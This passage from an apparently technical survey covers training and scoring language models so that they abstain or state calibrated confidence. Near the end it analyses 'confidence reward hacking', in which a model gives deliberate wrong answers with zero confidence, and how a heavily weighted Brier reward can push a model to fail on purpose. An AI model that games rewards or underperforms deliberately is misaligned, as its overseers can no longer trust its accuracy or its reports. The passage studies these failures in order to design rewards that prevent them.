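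The trade-off between right and wrong answers was more severe on harder questions. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require the model to combine several facts, the binary reward produced 26.1% right answers and 73.7% wrong ones, compared with 15.0% and 15.9% for the three-valued reward. The three-valued reward thus gave about 11 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

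Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

But their main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the average score at L = 1 and uses the same threshold as the middle row. At L = 3 the order changes, and the middle model loses 1.6 points per 100 questions while the cautious one gains 3.1. So the result supports matching the training penalty to how bad an error really is, but it doesn't show that 0 is the right reward for abstaining in general.

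Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested this idea of matching more thoroughly. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. They trained six versions, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and scored each version at every penalty.

Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. Penalties from 1 to 5 brought errors below 2% by the end of training. In a separate test, the L = 1 model got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves at most 3% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones, so it abstained mostly on puzzles it would probably have failed.

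No single model did best at every penalty. The model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 per puzzle when errors had no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The L = 5 model averaged between 0.66 and 0.55 across the whole range of penalties. The best model at each penalty was usually the one trained at or near that penalty.

Abstentions can also be useful to the person running the system. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the L = 1 model the same puzzle again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times. Because its replies vary, it answered on some later attempts. The share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, compared with 85% for the model that always answered, while errors stayed below 8%. Retrying works when a fresh attempt at the reasoning can succeed. It would probably help less with a question about the dose of a medicine that the model has never read about.

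### Never abstaining and always abstaining

These rewards can fail in two opposite ways. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into both with small models.

Training can reinforce an abstention only if the model produces one. Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, abstained on 0.03% of maths competition problems even when the prompt told it to answer only if certain. Jha and colleagues sampled eight replies per problem, so at that rate about one set of eight in 400 would contain an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model's maths accuracy had risen from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained.

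To get the model to start abstaining, they first trained it on example answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know". Reward training then gave 35% right answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions. They describe this as halving the errors, which is true compared with the original model. But compared with reward training alone, this method gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and avoided only 8 wrong ones. No error penalty L makes that worthwhile, because the model that never abstains scores higher when L is below about 1.9, and always abstaining scores higher when L is above that.

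The same small model failed in the opposite way on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold t | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The threshold formula explains most of this pattern. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions and Qwen on 67.5%. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should abstain on every question once t exceeds its overall accuracy. For Granite, t passes that point between the second and third rows, where its abstentions jump. Qwen's accuracy is above every threshold in the table.

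Granite did have some ability to tell, because at a reward of 0 it was right on 15% of the questions and wrong on 6%. Had it behaved the same way at +0.3, it would have averaged about 0.32 per question. Constant abstention earns 0.30, so the collapse cost it almost nothing, and training had little reason to prevent it. (Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences between their results mean little.)

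Mohamadi and colleagues saw both a temporary and a permanent collapse. At L = 10, abstentions rose to about 90% early in training, then settled at around 40% as the model went back to answering the easy puzzles. At L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. This was a training failure rather than a sensible response to the penalty, because the L = 10 model averaged 0.56 per puzzle even with a penalty of 20 per error. The length rule may have contributed. A reply over the limit lost one and a half times the penalty for an error, and about 40% of replies were too long at the start of training, so a short "I don't know" was also the easiest way to avoid that loss.

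*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this "abstention trap" works. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. In these groups, abstentions always have a positive advantage, whatever the size of the penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the penalty's size, so a small penalty pushes the model towards abstention as strongly as a large one. If these groups outnumber those that favour answering, abstentions spread to questions the model could have learned to answer. Once every reply is an abstention, every advantage is zero and learning stops.

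Their remedy is a reward that depends on the other replies in the group. If at least one reply is right, the question counts as answerable, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. Among the five dosage replies, A is correct, so E ("I don't know") earns −1, the same as the confident overdose. Without A, E would earn +1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain binary reward, which doesn't encourage abstention in groups without a right answer. In the second, all questions use the new reward. When Gao and colleagues tried a purely binary first stage, the model produced no abstentions to reward by the second stage, so it never abstained again. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar to the new reward by labelling questions as unknown before training. With their three-valued reward, this made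 results slightly worse, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

These are Gao and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

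KARL gives more right answers than the untrained model and far fewer wrong ones. Whether it beats the fixed reward depends on L, the penalty for an error. Binary training scores highest when L is below about 0.5, KARL between 0.5 and 1.5, the fixed reward between 1.5 and about 3, and constant abstention above that. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed reward already scores highest at L = 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on both models, but their reliability score gives constant abstention 0 and heavily marks down models that abstain often.

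KARL also doesn't let the trainer set the threshold for what counts as known. Suppose a model gets a question right one time in ten. A group of eight replies would contain at least one right answer 57% of the time, so training would usually punish the model for abstaining, even though it nearly always gets the question wrong. That may be reasonable for trivia, where the model might still learn the answer. For questions about doses, a trainer would want a much stricter threshold.

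### Stating the reward in the prompt

A developer could skip the training and tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models from 2025, using penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 on school maths problems and two harder sets of multiple-choice questions. A penalty of 100 gives a confidence threshold for answering of 0.99. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and on the maths problems the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

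Kalai and colleagues got a better response in tests they ran in February 2026. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score at that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, and the models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. These models were newer, and it may be easier to recognise an obscure fact as unknown than to spot a slip in a chain of reasoning. But scores were negative at higher penalties because the models still answered far too often.

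*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller prompt that asks the model for its confidence, states a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds five short principles about truthfulness and evidence. On PopQA, which covers many little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without the prompt and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of them wrong. The researchers also made the model guess after each abstention, which showed that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

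The wording mattered more than the numbers. Zong and colleagues multiplied the announced penalty by 100, which should have stopped nearly all answers, but about 42% of the answers the model gave were still wrong. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 cut that share to 28.5%. At that setting, abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so the model would have maximised its score by never answering, yet it still gave about two-thirds of the answers that it had right.

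Prompts can also make models abstain too often. When asked to say "I don't know" if uncertain, with no payoffs or principles in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B only 0.2%. Asking for a confidence level helped prevent this. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their full prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

Training applies the penalty directly, so its effect doesn't depend on the model interpreting an instruction correctly. But the trained model has a single built-in threshold unless the trainer averages over many thresholds, as some scoring rules do. A prompt can set a new threshold for each user without access to the model's parameters, though the model may respond to it weakly or in the wrong proportion.

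### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes regular figures on guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L = 1. Its "hallucination rate" is a different quantity:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

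The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It doesn't measure what share of the model's answers are false. A model that gets 90 questions right and 6 wrong, and abstains on 4, has a hallucination rate of 60%. One that gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 60, has a rate of only 25%, even though half of its answers are false.

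After its release in late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Fable would rank above Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

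Both score well above earlier models. When the benchmark first appeared, only four of the 40 models had a net score above zero, and the highest score was 13, by Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

In late October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. In an earlier version of the table, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a rate that low by abstaining on nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows.

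OpenAI's models have guessed much more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these earlier figures aren't strictly comparable with the rates for the two Gemini 4 models.

Artificial Analysis has also partly done what Kalai and colleagues wanted, by including abstention in its main index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the index's weight and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%.

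However, using a ratio can lower a model's index when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose a model has Fable 5.1's approximate results on 100 questions: 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 others. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it replaces one abstention with a right answer, the rate rises to 22/31, or 71%. At these weights, that rise lowers the index slightly more than the gain in accuracy raises it. This can't happen with a fixed error penalty, because a right answer always scores more than an abstention.

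## Scoring rules that make honest confidence pay

Under a fixed error penalty L, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above a threshold t. At L = 3, t is 75%, and a right answer gets the same score whether the model was 76% or 99% sure. The user can't tell the two cases apart. If the model also states its confidence c, the trainer can score that too, but the scoring rule must not reward exaggeration.

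Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. A binary reward is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores c.

### The Brier, logarithmic and linear scores

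Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, and write the outcome as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is −(c − outcome)². Its average is

−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c. The term before it is 0 when c = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability.

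The logarithmic score is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its average is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which has the slope

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)

The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the average again peaks at c = p.

A linear score, −|c − outcome|, has an average of −p + (2p − 1)c. This is a straight line in c, so the best report is 1 if p is above a half and 0 if p is below it. The table shows the average scores of a model that is right 70% of the time.

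| Stated confidence | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1 | −0.30 | minus infinity | −0.30 |

The linear score rewards this model for claiming certainty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that one recent reward for language models, based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is also not proper.

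The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. A wrong answer given with certainty receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so trainers who use the logarithmic score usually keep c slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

### From one threshold to all of them

Proper scores can also be built from the abstention rewards of the previous section. Imagine putting the same question to the model once for every threshold t between 0 and 1, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c would answer at every threshold below c and abstain at every threshold above it. If the trainer gives each threshold a weight w(t), the rewards add up to

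right answer: f(c) = ∫ w(t) dt

wrong answer: g(c) = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

with both integrals running from 0 to c. Tan and colleagues prove that the result is proper for any weights that are never negative, and strictly proper if they are positive everywhere. To see why, average the two rewards, using the probability p of being right:

p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c) = ∫ w(t) × (p − t)/(1 − t) dt

Thresholds below p add to this total and thresholds above p subtract from it, so the total is largest when the integral stops at p, which means stating c = p.

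Different weights produce different scores. With w = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². This is the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for being right. With w = 1, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). With w = 1/t, the rewards are the logarithmic score plus a constant, as long as the trainer leaves out thresholds very close to 0, where the weights would add up to infinity.

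Confidence-based marking, the three-level exam scheme, is a coarse version of the same construction. It puts a weight of 1 on each of the thresholds 0, 2/3 and 0.8, where the penalties are 0, 2 and 4. The running totals are 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and 0, −2 or −6 for a wrong one, which are the marks in Gardner-Medwin's scheme.

Giving all thresholds equal weight doesn't determine which score to use, because the score also depends on how the rewards are scaled. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescaled the rewards at each threshold t to +1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The best decision at each threshold stays the same, but equal weights on this scale produce the Brier version, while equal weights on the original scale produce c and c + ln(1 − c).

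The choice affects whether overstating or understating confidence is penalized more. Under the Brier version, the model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.04, compared with saying 70%, whether it says 90% or 50%. With w = 1, which puts relatively more weight on high thresholds, it loses 0.13 by saying 90% and 0.05 by saying 50%. For questions about doses, a trainer would probably want the second kind of rule.

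To apply these scores to the five replies, we assume "certain" means 99% confidence and "I doubt it" means 30%. "I don't know" counts as abstaining at every threshold. The number in brackets is again the advantage without GRPO's extra division.

| Reply | w = 2(1 − t) | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: "50 mg, certain" | 1.00 (+1.21) | 0.99 (+2.25) |
| B: "55 mg, certain" | −0.98 (−0.77) | −3.62 (−2.36) |
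| C: "500 mg, certain" | −0.98 (−0.77) | −3.62 (−2.36) |
| D: "500 mg, but I doubt it" | −0.09 (+0.12) | −0.06 (+1.20) |
| E: "I don't know" | 0 (+0.21) | 0 (+1.26) |

This is OpenAI's five-step order. It holds for any positive weights the trainer picks, because f and g both start at 0, and as confidence rises, f increases and g decreases. The weights set the sizes of the gaps between steps, which the published order left open.

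The bonus for a right answer is needed to keep the model from gaining by making deliberate errors. Under the plain Brier score, the best possible result is 0, which a model can get by being right with full confidence or wrong with none. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.21 if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly. It could get 0 by writing something it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. With the bonus, an honest attempt with probability p of being right averages p², which is never worse than the 0 for a deliberate error. But if the trainer doubles the weight of the Brier part and leaves the bonus at 1, deliberate errors again score higher than honest attempts on every question where the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

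### Which wrong answer got the probability

Replies B and C still tie. Stated confidence c describes only the chance that the model's own answer is right, so a score that depends only on c and correctness can't distinguish 55 mg from 500 mg. To distinguish them, the trainer needs the model to spread its probability over several possible answers.

Suppose the possible doses are 50, 55 and 500 mg, in that order, and 50 mg is right. One forecast gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so it puts four times as much probability on the overdose. From here on, the figures are losses, so lower is better. (Both conventions are common. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work counts this way, and that "loss functions" might be a better name.)

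The logarithmic loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for both forecasts. The Brier loss adds up the squared error for each option, and the order of the options doesn't matter:

0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42 = 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.4²

The ranked probability score separates them. It turns the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the dose is at most some amount, and adds up the Brier losses on those. The right answer to both "at most 50 mg?" and "at most 55 mg?" is yes. The first forecast gives these probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the second gives 0.5 and 0.6:

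first forecast: (1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.9)² = 0.26

second forecast: (1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.41

The score is still proper because honest probabilities give the lowest expected Brier loss on each question, and therefore the lowest expected total.

This version counts steps along the list, so the gap from 55 to 500 mg counts the same as the gap from 50 to 55. The continuous version scores the forecast at every possible dose, which weights each gap by its width. The losses become 5.7 and 72.5, a much larger difference. If a forecast puts all its probability on one dose, the continuous loss is the distance from the truth, which is 5 for "55 mg, certain" and 450 for "500 mg, certain". A proper score can therefore take distance into account, but the trainer has to get a whole distribution from the model and choose a scale.

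### Should accuracy reward closeness to the truth?

Philosophers have argued about whether this is the right way to measure accuracy. One group, following Karl Popper, studies truthlikeness, or how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. A second group scores degrees of belief and tries to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of being accurate. The second group generally has to assume that the measure of accuracy is proper.

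Counting the statements someone gets right and wrong isn't enough to measure how close they are to the truth. Suppose there are eight planets. Someone who believes there are seven is right that there are at least six, and someone who believes there is only one is wrong about that. But the second person is right that there are either one or eight, and the first is wrong. Over all such statements, the two are right equally often, so a measure of closeness has to give some statements more weight than others.

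Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, argued that weighting also fails. His principle of Proximity says that if all of a person's probability is on false answers, moving all of it to the one closest to the truth can't make the person less accurate. He proved that no proper measure that meets some standard conditions can fully respect this principle.

The dosage question shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the right dose is 50 mg, one forecaster is certain of 55 mg, and another splits the probability equally between 45 and 55 mg. Every dose either forecaster considers possible is off by 5 mg, so proximity requires the certain forecaster to count as at least as accurate as the other. But the ranked probability score, using the doses 45, 50 and 55 mg, gives a loss of 1 for certainty and only 0.5 for the split. The split does better because the score squares errors. Giving a falsehood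 a probability of one half adds a quarter as much loss as being certain of it, so dividing the probability between two falsehoods lowers the total. Oddie shows that every proper measure in the class he considers has a similar feature.

He also considers the logarithmic score, which breaks one of his conditions because its losses have no upper limit. But it assigns an infinite loss to certainty in any false answer, so it can't rank 55 mg above 500 mg. He leaves open whether a measure that doesn't simply add up losses across statements could work, though he thinks it's unlikely.

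In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Dunn (2018) rejects Proximity instead. A forecaster who stops spreading her belief over several false answers and becomes certain of one has overcommitted, and Dunn argues that this can outweigh the gain in closeness to the truth. He recommends proper scores that give extra weight to the statements people care about.

Dunn was also responding to Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who objected that the Brier score can get worse when someone rules out a falsehood. Suppose the correct dose is 50 mg, and a forecaster assigns probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to 50, 55 and 500 mg. Evidence then rules out 500 mg, and the probabilities become 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The logarithmic loss falls from 1.39 to 1.10, but the Brier loss rises from 0.875 to 0.889. That looks absurd, since the forecaster has correctly excluded a tenfold overdose.

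Dunn replies that the verdict should depend on where the freed probability goes. The ranked probability score works this way. Its loss falls from 0.625 to 0.444 here because most of the probability moves to 55 mg. If the evidence had ruled out 55 mg, and two thirds of the probability had ended up on 500 mg, the loss would have risen from 0.81 to 0.89. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson don't accept this kind of answer. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, they argue that the history of science is full of counterexamples to the standard scoring rules, and that accuracy can't be the only thing that makes beliefs good.

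Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replaces Proximity with a weaker requirement. If two forecasts differ only in that the probabilities of two wrong answers on the same side of the truth are swapped, the forecast that gives the closer answer the higher probability should count as more accurate. She proves that the Brier score applied to "at most" statements, which is in effect the ranked probability score, meets this requirement.

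The condition about sides is needed because moving probability further from the truth can lower the loss if it crosses to the other side. Suppose the possible doses are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 mg, and 50 mg is right. A forecast with 90% on 40 mg and 10% on 45 mg has a loss of 1.81. Moving the 10% from 45 to 60 mg puts it further from the truth, yet the loss falls to 1.64. Schoenfield, who found the same kind of case, explains that the score rewards both closeness to the truth and spreading probability evenly over falsehoods. She defends the second on practical grounds. If people bet on their beliefs at odds nobody can predict, a probability of x in a false statement costs them x²/2 on average, so they lose less by splitting a given probability between two false statements than by putting it all on one.

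For someone designing a reward, propriety seems much harder to give up than Proximity, as one of Schoenfield's examples shows. A person thinks there is a 90% chance of eight planets and a 10% chance of only one. If the score rewards closeness, she might be tempted to move the 10% from one planet to seven, which would score better if there are eight. Under the ranked probability score, her honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.63 and the altered one 0.69, so she does better to report honestly. If the score used absolute errors instead of squared ones, the losses would be 1.26 and 0.78, and she would do better to alter her forecast. A model trained on absolute errors would learn to report unjustified probabilities.

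The philosophical argument continues. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, again defends a unified account against Oddie.

### Miller's objection

All of this assumes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. In 1974 the philosopher David Miller gave an example that casts doubt on this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) calls the objection behind the example the most powerful argument against measuring truthlikeness by similarity.

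Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" makes one mistake and "cold, dry and still" makes three, so the first is closer to the truth. Now suppose we call weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", and the second becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan".

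| Forecast | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The order has reversed, although the weather and the forecasts are the same. Logic alone favours neither vocabulary. The new words are defined by combining the old ones, but someone who grew up with "Minnesotan" could just as well define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither".

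One reply is that some properties are more real than others, and that science can find out which, perhaps by looking at which ones play a part in cause and effect. Rain fills reservoirs, for example, while it's hard to think of anything that being Minnesotan does. But nobody can judge closeness until they know which properties count.

Pavel Tichý gave a more radical reply, denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On his view, a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are its neighbours, and the two vocabularies assign different neighbours. This removes the contradiction, but it has the serious drawback that people using different basic concepts could no longer compare how close their theories are to the truth.

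Schoenfield suggests a more practical approach, in which closeness depends on what the answer is for. If 15 guests are coming, a host who needs enough chairs would rather have an estimate that is off by one than by two. For a host planning a game for pairs, 13 is a better wrong answer than 14 because 13, like 15, is odd. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, similarly argues that the right way to score probabilities depends heavily on context.

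The practical approach suits training best, because a trainer has a purpose in mind and doesn't need a measure that works for every purpose. But the trainer has to choose the measure deliberately, because two ordinary measures can rank the same wrong answers in opposite orders, even without invented words. In the four-option exam question, the right dose is 50 mg. By difference, 5 mg is closer than 100 mg, because it is off by 45 mg rather than 50 mg. By ratio, 100 mg is closer, because it is twice the right dose while 5 mg is a tenth of it.

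A bad choice of scale does limited damage if the score is proper. If a trainer adds up Brier losses on the three yes-or-no questions, honest probabilities will give the lowest expected loss under either description of the weather. The choice of description still changes which errors are penalized most.

### Leaning towards a wrong answer or towards "I don't know"

Probability that isn't on the right answer can also go to "I don't know". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposed a score for evaluating models that takes this into account. The evaluator adds "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question and works out how likely the model is to give each one. In its simplest form, the Distributional Correctness Score is

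(probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The score runs from −1 to 1. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, full confidence in wrong answers scores −1, and abstaining with certainty scores 0.

Burns compares two models that both give the right option a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = +0.12. Both models get the same logarithmic score. If "I don't know" is treated as one more wrong option, the first model has a slightly better Brier score, with a loss of 0.529 against 0.537, because its errors are more spread out.

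Burns tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The highest score was 0.19, by Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, where its ordinary accuracy was 68%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored almost exactly 0 when Burns scored only its top choice, as +1, 0 or −1, but −0.34 on the new score. Its top choices gained about as many points as they lost, but much of its remaining probability was on wrong answers.

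The score is "intentionally not a proper scoring rule". Burns argues that a benchmark question has one definite answer, so it makes no sense to ask a model how often each option is correct. This argument isn't very convincing, because a probability can describe what the model knows even if the fact is settled, and anyone can check whether the model is calibrated.

Because Burns's score is not proper, a model trained with it as a reward does best by reporting either certainty or complete abstention. Suppose a model thinks one of two doses is 70% likely to be right and the other 30%. Reporting those probabilities scores 0.16 on average, while putting everything on the likelier dose scores 0.40. If no option is above 50%, the model does best by putting everything on "I don't know", which scores 0. A fixed error penalty of L = 1 leads to the same policy, with the same switch at 50%. Burns's score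 can distinguish between models that were not trained on it, but training on it would remove the doubts it was designed to measure.

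## Training models to state how sure they are

A proper score gives the best average reward for honest confidence, but training may still fail to produce an honest model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer. It then writes a short analysis of what might be wrong and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reply earns

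right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

This is the Brier score with the bonus from the previous section. The table shows scores for the five replies to the dosage question, this time with "certain" meaning 95% and "I doubt it" meaning 20%. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

| Reply | c | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "50 mg, certain" | 0.95 | 0.9975 | +1.17 |
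| B: "55 mg, certain" | 0.95 | −0.9025 | −0.73 |
| C: "500 mg, certain" | 0.95 | −0.9025 | −0.73 |
| D: "500 mg, but I doubt it" | 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.13 |
| E: "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | +0.17 |

Training on this group makes the doubtful overdose slightly more likely, because the two confident errors bring the mean below zero. If the group contained four copies of A and one of D, D's advantage would be −0.83.

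### What RLCR did to accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of maths, science, trivia and common-sense questions.

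Besides the expected calibration error, they report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 if stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even if the calibration error is 0, and it is 1 if every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
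|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After binary training, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers (37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere), as it would if the model claimed certainty every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. But much of the improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence overall. The average squared error of the stated confidence fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and a model that stated 62% confidence after every answer would have scored about 0.24.

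The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Asking the binary-trained model for the same analysis only cut its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

Training on 15,000 maths problems gave similar results. Accuracy in maths was 72.7%, against 72.9% with a binary reward, and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried a warm-up on 500 example analyses written with the help of a stronger model. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

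In the published abstract, Damani and colleagues report "no loss in accuracy" with RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026) reran the comparison in *RL-ARC*, training three models on maths problems with the RLCR and binary rewards. Accuracy in maths was lower with RLCR than with binary training, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The loss in accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

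### When failing on purpose pays

A trainer who cares a lot about calibration might give the Brier part more weight. With weight k, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². A model that tries its best, has probability p of being right and reports it honestly then averages

p − kp(1 − p)

A deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so an honest attempt scores lower on average whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. Doubling the weight to k = 2 gives the 50% limit from the previous section, and k = 4 raises it to 75%. When k is 1 or less, failing on purpose never scores higher than an honest attempt.

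If the weight k is too large, a model's average reward can also fall as it gets better at solving a problem. At k = 2, a model with a 10% chance of solving the problem gets an average reward of −0.08, and one with a 25% chance gets −0.125. Training would push a model in that range towards solving the problem less often.

Tan and colleagues looked for this confidence reward hacking in practice. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on maths problems and on HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows its accuracy after training.

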